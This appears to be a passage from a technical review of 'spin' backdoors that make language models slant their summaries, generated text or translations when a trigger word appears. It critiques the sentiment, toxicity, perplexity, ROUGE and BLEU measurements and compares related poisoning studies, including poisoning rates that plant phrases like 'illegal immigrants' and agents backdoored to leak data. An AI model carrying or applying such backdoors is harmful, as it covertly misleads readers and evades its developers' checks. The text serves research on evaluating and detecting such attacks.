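The clean model scores 31.3% on general toxicity, probably because the classifier's 16 labels don't include a "non-toxic" option rather than because nearly a third of the BBC-style summaries are abusive. If Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assign each summary the label with the highest score, even a harmless summary must receive one of the 16, and about three in ten summaries are labelled as general toxicity.

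They do not state the rule, so this explanation is unconfirmed. But it fits their training loss, cross-entropy, which in its usual form treats the labels as mutually exclusive.

On this reading, the rise from 31.3% to 48.9% means that general toxicity outranked the other 15 labels more often. It would not mean that about half of the triggered summaries were offensive, since a label can rank first with a very low score. Only one label can rank first, so an insulting summary that scored slightly higher on general toxicity would not count as an insult. Counting only the top label could therefore make the insult figures too low, while making the general toxicity figures look too high. Reporting how many summaries exceed a fixed toxicity score would avoid both problems.

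Some of the change is still real. The model spun for general toxicity described "a rapist lion" and used an obscenity about the communities around Livingston. The model spun for insults called the lion "lazy", which is much milder, and it is unclear which kind of output is more typical.

### One-word viewpoints

Entailment could in principle come closer to measuring a viewpoint, because the attacker can choose any hypothesis. A sentence such as "The government's housing policy is working" expresses an opinion about a specific subject, whereas the single word "success" does not identify who succeeded or at what. A single word is also an odd input for a classifier trained on pairs of sentences.

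The published samples suggest that the models often satisfied this test by using the word itself, which appears in three of the four. One begins "A success story for a lion", another calls Livingston one of the "success stories" of a Labour election victory, and a third mentions "disaster-hit devastation". The article about Livingston reports no Labour victory. It says the Scottish National Party won the seat comfortably in 2015 and that a new vote is approaching.

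Four samples are too few to show how common this is, but counting how often "success" and "disaster" appear in the triggered outputs would be a simple check. If these words account for most of the gains of 28.8 and 38.3 points, the largest effects in the table are close to those of a conventional backdoor that inserts a chosen word. If a spun model achieved its gains with varied wording, that would be better evidence of a shift in viewpoint.

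### Slant as unequal treatment

More recent work on political bias defines slant by comparing texts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies "covert political bias", in which a model treats the two sides of politics differently without openly taking a position. The paper illustrates this with two sentences about a speech. One says that the speech was well received but included controversial claims, and the other gives the same facts in the opposite order. The sentences use nearly identical words but leave the reader with different impressions.

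Phan and colleagues' taxonomy lists 38 manipulation techniques in seven categories, including adding caveats for only one side, demanding more evidence from one side, and blaming a group in one case but only its extremists in the other. To detect these techniques, they give the tested model the same instruction about two paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. A language model then scores the two answers together as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The tested model's Sentiment Consistency is the average score over all pairs, converted to a percentage, where higher means more even treatment.

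The 2021 predicate m(y) evaluates one output at a time, so it cannot separate a biased summary from an accurate summary of bad news. A paired score measures whether the output is harsher on one subject than on its counterpart. Phan and colleagues argue that many of these techniques are defensible individually and detectable as bias only in aggregate. If so, no test of single outputs could catch them.

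A model can do well on the paired score by hedging or refusing on every political question, since it then treats both sides equally. Phan and colleagues therefore add a Helpfulness Consistency score, which measures whether each answer engages with the request. A spun summariser is scored on its main task as well as on its slant for a similar reason.

They also avoid using the same grader for training and testing. When they trained Qwen3-14B to be more even-handed, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the scores during training and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the result. They used separate judges because such models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. The trained model's Sentiment Consistency, as graded by GPT-5.5, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, compared with 47.4% for the best of the other models they tested. They found that the ranking of models stayed the same with other judges. However,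 all the judges use the same taxonomy of 38 techniques, so changing the judge does not test whether those techniques are the right ones.

Phan and colleagues studied biases that models have without any known attack, so their percentages are not comparable with meta-task accuracy. A tester could adapt the method to spin quite easily by giving the summariser an article about one company, then the same article with a rival's name substituted, and asking a judge to compare the two summaries. Because the events would be identical, nobody would have to decide whether two political figures are true counterparts. The test would also detect slant in who gets the blame or whose claims receive a caveat, which a "positive" or "negative" label cannot describe.

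### Effects on readers

All these scores measure properties of text, but a propagandist wants to change what people think or do. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether readers find spun text believable or persuasive, leaving that to later work. They warned that the effect of propaganda is difficult to measure even when people write it. A study would have to control for who takes part, which topics they read about, where they encounter the text and how the researchers measure influence.

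They do give one reason to expect that short summaries could matter: people sometimes share a link without opening it, so the summary may be all they read of the story. But a slanted summary might spread widely without changing many opinions.

There is some evidence that AI models can change people's opinions. Phan and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues showing that leading models frequently push their users towards particular political positions. They add that people often regard such models as neutral sources and that covert bias is hard to notice in any single answer. Their own experiments measure the models' answers, not readers' reactions. The work by Potter and colleagues concerns leading models' influence on their users, so it does not measure the effect of a one-sentence news summary from a spun model.

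The attack changes only some of the summaries, so its average effect on readers would be smaller than the effect of a single changed summary. Suppose that reading a positive summary instead of a negative one raises a reader's opinion of a company by 5 points on a 100-point scale (an invented figure). Positive spin raised the share of positive summaries by 24.1 percentage points, so the average effect of one summary would be about 0.241 × 5, or 1.2 points. This calculation assumes that readers agree with the Yelp classifier about which summaries are positive.

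One experiment could test both assumptions. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either the clean or the spun model's summary of the same triggered article, then ask them how favourable the text was and what they thought of the company. They would check the classifier by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the text, and measure the influence of the spin by the difference in opinion of the company between the two groups.

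## Measuring damage to the model's ordinary work

An attacker needs the spun model to keep performing its main task well. Readers may dismiss a garbled summary, and a developer who downloads a model that performs badly will probably choose another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore report a main-task score beside every meta-task score: perplexity for text generation, ROUGE for summarisation and BLEU for translation. All three compare the model with human-written text and don't measure whether its output is true.

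### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a held-out text, one token at a time. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/26 would have a perplexity of 26. The clean GPT-2 generator scored 26.3 on news articles, so it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 3.8%. The generator with positive spin scored 26.6 without the trigger and 29.4 with it, so the trigger lowered the average probability to about 3.4%.

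Part of that rise comes from the slant itself, not from damage. The held-out articles are not slanted, so a model that has learned to produce praise after the trigger gives less probability to the neutral words that follow it. Its perplexity would rise even if all its output were fluent.

The trigger itself is also hard to predict. If the clean model gives an inserted trigger a probability of one in a million, that one word would raise perplexity from 26.3 to about 28.6 in a passage of 128 tokens, the length used in these experiments. The spun model was trained on text containing the trigger and should give it a higher probability, but a fair comparison still requires measuring the clean model's perplexity on the same altered text.

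Perplexity also does not directly measure what the model writes, because testers calculate it on other people's text. A tester could not tell from these figures that the spun generator can use "fantastic" three times in four sentences.

### ROUGE

ROUGE counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of adjacent words. In both cases:

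P = matching sequences / sequences in the output

R = matching sequences / sequences in the reference

F = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest list of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. Researchers often multiply all these scores by 100.

If the reference is "Council approves new bridge" and the output is "Council approves splendid new bridge", all four reference words appear among the five output words, so P = 4/5, R = 4/4 and ROUGE-1 is 0.89. The output has four pairs of adjacent words and the reference has three. They share "Council approves" and "new bridge", so P = 2/4, R = 2/3 and ROUGE-2 is 0.57.

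| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approves splendid new bridge | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Council approves dreadful new bridge | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Council approves no new bridge | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Councillors vote for another crossing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording a summary keeps, so a high score doesn't mean that the summary is neutral or true. Summaries that praise, condemn or misreport their subject can all get the same scores, while a reasonable paraphrase can score zero.

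The same thing happens in the December paper's samples. The clean model's summary of the escaped-lion article has a ROUGE-1 of 47.6. The summary that calls the animal "a lazy lion" scores 56.2, and the one that calls it "a rapist lion" scores 52.4. For the Livingston article, the summary that invents a Labour election victory scores 37.0, against 32.1 for the clean model. Of the twelve spun summaries printed for these two articles, nine score higher than the clean model's summary of the same article. Scores for single articles vary too much to show that spin improves summaries, but these samples do show that a slanted adjective or an invented event need not lower the score much.

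Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge in the July paper that ROUGE does not capture meaning, and they use changes in it as a proxy for whether the summary still fits its context. They say they did not use BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings and so gives credit for synonyms, because nobody had yet extended it to models of this kind. That reason is hard to follow, since BERTScore's developers presented it as a way to evaluate generated text.

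### BLEU

BLEU scores a translation by its longer matches as well as its single words. Let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference translation. Then:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU has no equivalent of R, so the factor B penalises translations that are too short. B equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/h) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and h the length of the output. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula.

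Suppose a ten-word translation matches its reference except for the fifth word. Nine of the ten words still match. But the wrong word belongs to two of the nine pairs, three of the eight three-word sequences and four of the seven four-word sequences, so:

BLEU = (9/10 · 7/9 · 5/8 · 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

ROUGE-1 for the same sentence would be 0.90. The penalty is smaller for longer sentences, so one wrong word in the middle of a thirty-word sentence gives a BLEU of 0.91.

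This affects how to read the 2021 results, in which spin lowered the German–English translator's BLEU score by 7.3 points and the XSum summariser's ROUGE-1 score by only 1.5. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the larger loss mainly to short texts, in which changing one word can greatly alter the meaning. But BLEU does not measure meaning, and by the arithmetic above, short translations would lose more points even if the changed word were a harmless synonym. The two losses are also on different scales, so they are not evidence that spin harms translation five times as much as summarisation.

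### Side effects with and without the trigger

Researchers studying conventional backdoors mostly need to know whether the model still works on ordinary inputs. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), for example, counts an attack as successful if the output contains a chosen keyword or sentence. It reports the change in BLEU or ROUGE to show whether a victim could notice the attack by testing the model on a development set. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) also checks for a chosen phrase in the translation and uses BLEU to compare the poisoned and clean models.

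Spin backdoors need more checks. Output on triggered inputs may get worse, and because the attacker wants people to read that output, its quality partly determines whether the attack succeeds. Output on ordinary inputs may get worse too. Even if its quality holds, its slant may change, which is easy to miss because neither perplexity nor ROUGE is designed to detect slant.

The table gives these measurements for three models with positive spin. "Quality" is perplexity for GPT-2, where lower is better, and ROUGE-1 for the two summarisers, where higher is better. BIGPATENT is the collection of American patents for which the sentiment classifier had labelled most ordinary summaries positive.

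| Model | Quality: clean | Quality: spun, trigger | Quality: spun, no trigger | Positive: clean | Positive: spun, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 26.3 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 48.3% | 34.8% |
| Summariser, XSum | 41.7 | 40.2 | 41.9 | 41.2% | 40.3% |
| Summariser, BIGPATENT | 40.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 | 83.6% | 44.3% |

The BIGPATENT model lost only 0.2 points of quality on triggered inputs, the smallest loss of the models compared, but its ordinary summaries went from mostly positive to mostly negative. GPT-2's ordinary text became 13.5 points less positive, while its perplexity barely changed. In both cases the attack changed the sentiment of text that doesn't mention the trigger. A company that paid for favourable coverage would also get less favourable coverage of its rivals.

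The likely cause is the loss term that rewards the opposite slant on inputs without the trigger. For GPT-2, the fixed weights may have contributed. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the XSum summariser with the same weights (α = 0.9 and c = 4), 32.4% of its ordinary summaries were positive, compared with 40.3% when MGDA set α.

That explanation does not cover BIGPATENT, since the summarisers normally used MGDA. The problem there may be that the summaries were so positive to begin with. If the classifier is 90% sure that a typical patent summary is positive, the term that rewards positive summaries of triggered patents has a loss of only about 0.1, which leaves little to gain. The term that rewards negative summaries of ordinary patents has a loss of about 2.3, or 0.58 after division by c = 4. This second term, meant as a correction, would then be more than five times as large as the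 one that creates the spin. On XSum, most clean summaries count as negative, so the imbalance would usually be reversed, which fits the small change in that row.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares the traces that backdoor attacks on image classifiers leave in the inputs, the model's internal features and its parameters. It warns that an attack can look stealthy on one metric while leaving obvious traces elsewhere, and recommends against basing a claim of stealth on any single metric.

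### How the baseline decides the result

With the trigger, 91.7% of the spun model's BIGPATENT summaries were positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report a gain of 8.1 points over the clean model, which scores 83.6%. But the spun model scores only 44.3% without the trigger, so a tester who compared its results with and without the trigger would report a gain of 47.4 points.

Both subtractions are correct. The 8.1 points are the change that readers of triggered summaries would see if somebody replaced the clean model with the spun one. The 47.4 points are the advantage that a patent with the trigger has over one without it in the same model's output, and 39.3 of those points come from making ordinary summaries more negative. Neither figure alone shows this, so a study should also report how far the untriggered score has moved from the clean model's.

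Only 16.4% of the clean summaries were not already positive, so the attack's gain of 8.1 points was 49% of the maximum possible, compared with 41% on XSum.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, show that an attack's success rate can mislead when researchers don't compare it with a clean model's. They studied classifiers attacked by rewriting texts in a particular style, such as that of poetry or the Bible, which serves as the trigger. On film reviews rewritten as poetry, a poisoned classifier gave the attacker's label 93.4% of the time, and a clean classifier did so 79.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for an attack that inserted a fixed trigger were 100% and 8.9%. The two attacks have similar raw success rates, but the backdoor adds about 14 points in the first and 91 in the second.

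Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high clean scores. Rewriting produced strange texts unlike the training data, which the classifier got wrong without any backdoor. It also sometimes changed the sentiment of the review, so that the attacker's label became the right one. They propose reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean models on the same triggered inputs:

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

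This is the same subtraction Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use for meta-task accuracy, except for the absolute value. The absolute value is a weakness because an attack that lowered the score by ten points would look as strong as one that raised it by ten.

Shen and colleagues call a success rate significantly overestimated when the clean model's rate is more than a quarter of it. By that standard, the raw scores with the trigger would overstate the success of five of the six attacks on XSum, all except the one that targets "disaster". The published table avoids this problem because it includes the clean scores and the gains.

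A clean score above zero may come from associations the model learned in training, rather than from the way testers alter the input. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, examined 44 combinations of models, tasks and target labels for programming code, and found that "natural backdoors" were widespread in models that nobody had attacked. These are ordinary features of the input, such as variable names, that push a model towards a particular output because the two often occurred together in training. Chen and colleagues found them weaker than deliberate backdoors but still strong enough to matter. Names in ordinary text can carry such associations too, so a test of spin needs a clean score for each name.

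### False triggers

The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, calculate it the same way as the attack success rate, by checking whether each output matches the attacker's chosen text.

Wang and colleagues tested models that write short descriptions of computer code. A poisoned model gives the same false description of any code that contains the trigger. The researchers measured the success rate, the false trigger rate and BLEU in every experiment. At poisoning rates of 0.5% to 1%, the success rate was always above 99% and the false trigger rate was mostly below 0.1%. The highest false trigger rate was 1.2%, for CodeT5 with 10% of its training data poisoned. In that experiment, another language model had written a different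 trigger for each example, which probably made accidental matches more likely.

Even a false trigger rate of 0.1% can be high if the trigger is rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the success rate is 99%. Among 10,000 inputs, the false description would appear about once because of the trigger and about ten times without it. Most of its appearances would serve no purpose for the attacker and might expose the attack.

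The BLEU scores in this study also need a clean baseline trained with the same batch size. The poisoned PLBART model scored 2.7 when trained in batches of 32 examples, while the clean version scored 18.3 with batches of one. All the models' scores fell as the batches grew, so the larger batches probably caused the drop rather than the poison.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) also reports these measurements separately, for agents trained to leak private data: the success rate, false triggers on 5,000 general-purpose queries, and a test of general conversational ability, on which the poisoned models lost less than 1%. One-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%. A rate of 0.1% is only about five of the 5,000 queries, so small differences at that level mean little.

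General-purpose queries are also an easy test, because few of them resemble the trigger. A harder test would use names similar to the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a summariser spun with the trigger "Twitter" also reacted unusually strongly to "Facebook".

For spin, counting the positive summaries produced without the trigger is not enough, because ordinary articles often warrant them. Without the trigger, 40.3% of the XSum model's summaries were labelled positive, but this is not its false trigger rate, since the clean model's share is 41.2%. A useful test has to compare the model with the clean one and look for changes in both directions. A test that looked only for an excess of positive summaries would pass the BIGPATENT model, even though its ordinary output had changed enormously, with 39.3 points fewer positive summaries than the clean model.

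A test of ordinary summaries should also compare the backdoored and clean models article by article. If the backdoor changed a tenth of the summaries from negative to positive and another tenth from positive to negative, the overall share of positive summaries would stay the same. A tester could count the articles whose two summaries receive different sentiment labels. Some labels would differ between any two training runs, so the tester would also need to compare two clean models to see how many differences to expect without an attack.

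### Checks of facts and meaning

Newer metrics can detect some of the errors that word overlap misses. Factual-consistency metrics compare a summary with the article rather than with a reference summary. Some use an entailment classifier to test whether the article supports the summary. Others, such as FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), generate questions from the summary, answer them from the article and check whether the answers match the summary.

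The spun summary of the Michelin article makes two claims that such a check could catch. It gives a price of £1.5bn, but the article text given to the model contains no such price. It also gives a 20% sales target, whereas the article mentions growth of around 20% a year as the past record of the business that Michelin was buying. A question about the price would have no answer in the article, and a question about the 20% should get a different answer from the article than from the summary.

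On XSum, however, the clean model and the human-written references would also fail some of these checks. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the model's input. The reference for the lion article places the park in the Western Cape, which the remaining text doesn't mention. Models trained on such pairs learn to add details missing from the input, which may be why the clean model put the park in the wrong part of the country. A spun model's factual-consistency score would therefore mean little unless compared with the clean model's score.

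Factual checks would also miss slant that comes from selecting true details. For example, the negative summary that mentions the earlier mauling uses an event from the article. A tester could measure meta-task accuracy separately for summaries that pass the factual check and those that fail. The model would be slanting its output mainly through emphasis if most of the gain came from summaries that pass, whereas the attack would be closer to fabrication if most came from those that fail.

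For translation, learned metrics such as COMET, introduced in 2020, use a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation, given the source sentence and a reference. This should reduce the penalty for harmless rewording. In one negatively spun translation in the December paper, rangers "are looking for a disgraced lion", while in the English reference they "are searching for a lion". The translation's BLEU score is 28.1, but deleting "disgraced" would not restore any four-word matches, because the words around it also differ from the reference. Most of the low score reflects ordinary differences in phrasing. COMET might score those differences more fairly, but it could also give too high a score to a fluent translation with one loaded adjective.

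Neither 2021 paper uses a factual-consistency metric or COMET. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite FEQA when they explain that ROUGE and BLEU do not measure truthfulness, but do not run it. It is unclear whether anyone has since scored a spun model with either kind of metric, so the share of spun summaries that contain false statements remains unknown.

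## Results for generation, summarisation and translation

In their December 2021 experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov spun models with 74 million to 406 million parameters, very small by current standards. They trained each model on one graphics card, four examples at a time, and aimed to finish every run within a day. Under those limits, the attack worked well for free text generation and unevenly for summarisation, and it came with a large drop in accuracy for translation.

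### Text generation

A model has the most room for slant in free text generation, because it has no article to summarise or sentence to translate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on CC-News, a collection of 708,241 English news articles, and held back 5% for testing.

With the trigger, 94.4% of the positively spun generator's outputs counted as positive, compared with 48.3% for the clean model. That gain of 46.1 points is 89% of the maximum possible. Perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4. Spinning the generator against a sentiment classifier built on GPT-2 instead produced a larger gain of 57.5 points and raised perplexity further, to 30.9.

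The two sample texts in the paper are less impressive than these scores. One continues the article about the Scottish town of Livingston and uses "fantastic" four times, once in saying that people "are being fantastic". It also mentions promises to improve the economy and adds that "those promises did not work", so its content is more negative than its adjectives suggest. In the sample about the escaped lion, two of the three uses of "fantastic" are in an invented quotation from South Africa's president.

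This repetition does not worsen perplexity, and each extra "fantastic" probably raises the sentiment classifier's positive score. A simple check would be to delete the most common words of praise from the outputs and run the classifier again. If the share of positive outputs fell back towards 48%, most of the effect would come from a few repeated words.

### Summarisation by dataset

The summariser was BART-base. Besides XSum's BBC articles, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested it on four collections with positive spin and the same trigger: BIGPATENT, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum and Newsroom. CNN/DailyMail contains news articles from those two outlets, SAMSum contains short chat conversations, and Newsroom contains articles from 38 publishers. The table below leaves out BIGPATENT, where the gain was 8.1 points over an unusually positive clean model. The table's second column gives the number of examples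 used in training divided by the size of the training set.

| Dataset | Passes through the training data | ROUGE-1: clean | ROUGE-1: spun, trigger | Positive: clean | Positive: spun, trigger | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 3.9 | 41.7 | 40.2 | 41.2% | 65.3% | 24.1 |
| SAMSum | 5.6 | 48.0 | 46.5 | 52.3% | 75.8% | 23.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.4 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 42.7% | 54.3% | 11.6 |
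| Newsroom | 0.4 | 38.6 | 35.0 | 48.9% | 51.3% | 2.5 |

The paper describes the results on the other datasets as similar to those on XSum. That is fair for SAMSum, but the gain on CNN/DailyMail is only half as large, and on Newsroom the attack practically failed. It turned about one extra summary in 40 positive and cost 3.7 points of ROUGE-1, more than twice the loss on XSum. (The published differences come from unrounded scores, so they can differ from the table by 0.1.)

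SAMSum has only 818 test conversations, but the standard error of each share is still less than two points, so sampling error cannot explain a gain of 23.5 points. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the 2.5-point gain on Newsroom, where the test used 10,000 articles, though a gain that small might disappear if the model were retrained.

Training time may explain part of the pattern. The Newsroom model was trained on less than half of the articles in its training set, while the XSum and SAMSum models went through theirs several times. The number of training steps matches the pattern less well, since the SAMSum model had only 20,000 steps and the CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom models had 100,000 each.

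The results may also depend on how people wrote the reference summaries. Those in XSum and SAMSum mostly rephrase their source, whereas those in CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom take much more of their wording directly from the article. A model that learns to copy sentences has fewer chances to choose a more positive word. Both explanations predict roughly the same order of results, so the figures in the table cannot distinguish between them. Because Newsroom contains both copied and rephrased summaries, a tester could distinguish between them by training the Newsroom model for longer and comparing the gain on articles with each kind of summary.

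### Translation

For translation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked two openly available Marian models, one from German to English (74.4 million parameters) and one from Russian to English (76.7 million). The triggers were abbreviations for the Soviet Union, "UdSSR" and "CCCP". Each test set had about 3,000 sentence pairs from WMT-16, a standard translation benchmark.

| Direction | BLEU: clean | BLEU: spun, no trigger | BLEU: spun, trigger | Target sentiment: clean | Target sentiment: spun, trigger | Gain in points |
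|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 39.4 | 39.4 | 32.1 | 31.2% | 53.6% | 22.4 |
| Russian–English | 29.7 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 34.5% | 48.1% | 13.6 |

The gains in the published table show that sentiment moved towards the target, but the table does not specify whether the target was positive or negative. The only sample translations in the paper have negative spin, which suggests a negative target. However, the clean scores of 31% to 35% on news text suggest a positive one, because the same classifier labelled 41.2% of the clean XSum summaries positive and 58.8% negative.

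With the trigger present, the German translation model lost 7.3 points of BLEU, or 19% of its score, and the Russian model lost 4.5 points, or 15%. The XSum summariser lost less than 4% of its ROUGE-1. The claim in the paper's abstract that spun models "largely maintain their accuracy metrics (ROUGE and BLEU)" is therefore true for translation only without the trigger.

A study of a different attack gives a rough idea of how large a 7.3-point loss is. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained three types of translation model on the same German–English data. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, scored 4.4 points higher than an older recurrent network. A loss of 7.3 points is therefore clearly not small, although points on different test sets are not strictly comparable.

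### Where the BLEU points went

Some of that loss probably comes from inserting the trigger rather than from the slant. For summarisation, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov replaced a name that appeared in both the article and its reference summary with the trigger. For translation, they put the trigger at a random place in the source sentence and left the reference translation unchanged, because the two texts are in different languages. They say in the main text that matched placement cannot be used for translation, but in an appendix they say that they left it out for simplicity and that a better version could put the trigger's translation into the reference.

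Their random method overwrites part of the source. In an article of several hundred words, one missing word rarely affects the summary. On XSum, random placement cost 1.2 points of ROUGE-1, slightly less than the 1.5 points for matched placement. A single sentence is much more fragile. Suppose that the trigger overwrites one word in the middle of a 25-word sentence, that the translation therefore has one wrong word, and that everything else matches the reference:

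BLEU = (24/25 · 22/24 · 20/23 · 18/22)^(1/4) ≈ 0.89

The same proportional loss would lower the German model's score of 39.4 by about 4 points and the Russian model's score of 29.7 by about 3. It would occur in any model, whether spun or clean.

The published baseline does not seem to include the loss from overwriting a word. The clean German model and the spun model without the trigger both score 39.4, which would be an odd coincidence if only the clean model's sentences had a word missing. If the baseline does leave out this loss, the overwritten word could account for more than half of the reported drop in BLEU. Running the clean model on the altered sentences would show how much the overwritten word lowers the score.

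Another likely cause is the mismatch between the translation models' vocabularies and the sentiment classifier's. The classifier's vocabulary includes 98% of GPT-2's tokens, but only 40% of the German–English model's and 33% of the Russian–English model's. The two lower percentages probably overstate the problem, because each translation model's vocabulary covers two languages, and many of the unmatched tokens must be pieces of German or Russian words that seldom appear in an English translation.

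Both models lost about 0.33 points of BLEU for each point of sentiment they gained, although the Russian model had the smaller overlap. The results therefore don't show that a poorer match increases the BLEU lost for a given amount of slant. The smaller overlap may have reduced the amount of slant, but two models in different languages are too few to tell.

The sample translations suggest a more basic difficulty, which is that a translator has few ways to add slant without adding an error. Besides the "disgraced lion", the paper prints an example in which "the Five Sisters", a group of old shale heaps near Livingston, becomes "the degraded five Sisters". Nothing in the human-written sentences corresponds to either adjective. A summariser can be negative by choosing which true event to report, but a translator has to keep everything in the sentence.

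### Articles that resist spin

On XSum, 58.8% of the clean model's summaries counted as negative, compared with 34.7% of the positively spun model's summaries when the trigger was present. If the attack turned few other summaries negative, it failed on about three in five of the summaries it needed to change.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the attack's failures to the position of the trigger, a name, and to the bleakness of some news. An attacker who knew where the name would appear could train the model for that position, but the name may appear anywhere. The summariser also reads only the first 512 tokens, so a name that appears later in a long article cannot activate the backdoor. The paper gives no success rates by position. Testers could measure the effect by placing the same trigger at the beginning, middle and end of the same articles.

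In an example from the July paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summariser produced a summary about a flood on the Danube that had forced about 1,000 people from their homes. When the trigger was present, the summary was instead about firefighters rescuing four farmers. The model can make bleak news sound positive in this way only if the article describes a rescue or the model invents one.

Spun summaries may contain invented claims. In the same paper, the spun summary of the Livingston article calls the town "home to some of the country's biggest employers". The article says that the mines have closed and that the economy now depends on what is left of small industry, shops and other work. The sentiment score counts this summary as a success, although an accurate summary might have failed on that measure.

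Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected positive spin to be harder than negative spin because about 60% of the news summaries were negative, but in their later results positive spin produced the larger gain. Negative news also cannot explain why the attack worked so much worse on Newsroom, where the clean summaries were more positive than on XSum.

### Why the results do not rank the tasks

The experiments differed in almost every setting, so their results are only weak evidence that generation is the easiest task to spin and translation the hardest.

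| | Generation | Summarisation (XSum) | Translation (German–English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 124 million | 140 million | 74 million |
| Loss weights | α = 0.9, c = 4 | α set by MGDA, c = 4 | α = 0.7, c = 2 |
| Training steps | Not reported | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Measure of quality | Perplexity | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
| Gain towards target sentiment | 46.1 points | 24.1 points | 22.4 points |

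The loss weights alone can change how the tasks rank. In the main results, summarisation comes slightly ahead of translation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained the XSum summariser with many fixed weights, including the ones they used for the other two tasks. With the translation weights, its gain was only 9.9 points, less than half the German translator's 22.4 with the same weights. With the generation weights, its gain was 11.0 points.

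Even with equal weights, the comparison would not be fair. The Marian models could already translate before the attack, whereas BART-base had to learn to summarise while it learned the slant. The quality measures also have no common scale, so there is no way to tell whether a rise of 3.1 in perplexity is better or worse than a loss of 1.5 points of ROUGE-1.

An experiment with fixed output text suggests the opposite order for generation and summarisation. In *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2023) trained models to produce a prepared passage whenever the input contained certain sentences about Mars. When they retrained all of a model's weights and put the trigger at the start of the input, poisoning 1% of the training data was enough for summarisation, but text completion needed at least 5%. They also used different models for the two tasks (T5-small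 and GPT-2), so their ranking has some of the same problems.

### Success as a share of fixed phrases

Conventional attacks are easier to score than spin because the attacker knows in advance which words should appear. The passage in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had nothing to do with the input and contained 12 medical terms. Their score, Target Match, is the average share of these target phrases that appears in an output. For N outputs and a set T of target phrases:

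Target Match = (1/N) Σ (number of phrases from T in the output / number of phrases in T)

They chose this over ROUGE because a model that completes text may finish the current sentence before it starts the attacker's passage. Those extra words would lower the attack's ROUGE score even if the model then produced the whole passage.

Target Match gives partial credit, so very different attacks can have the same average score. An average of 0.5 could mean that every output contains six of the 12 terms, or that half of the outputs contain all 12 and the rest contain none. The model reliably produces the full passage on some inputs only in the second case. A report should therefore include the distribution of scores as well as the average.

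Jiang and colleagues also calculate the score on inputs without the trigger, which serves the same purpose as a false trigger rate. This score stayed below 0.05 for text completion. The method works because medical terms, unlike words of praise, seldom appear in their test texts by chance.

*Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, focused on prefix-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The prefix-tuning settings and the trigger's design most affected how successful the attack was and how well it stayed hidden.

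### Success as a planted word or phrase

Attacks on translation usually change a word or two. Xu and colleagues made models translate the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees", and the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". They counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact malicious phrase. In their largest test, which aimed to produce "illegal immigrants", they added poisoned sentence pairs to the 29.6 million pairs used to train the system that won a major translation competition in 2019.

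| Poisoned pairs | Attack success rate | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The training data also contained 6,356 correct translations of the German words for "immigrant". The attack reached 53% with only a third as many poisoned pairs, and BLEU scores on ordinary text did not reveal it.

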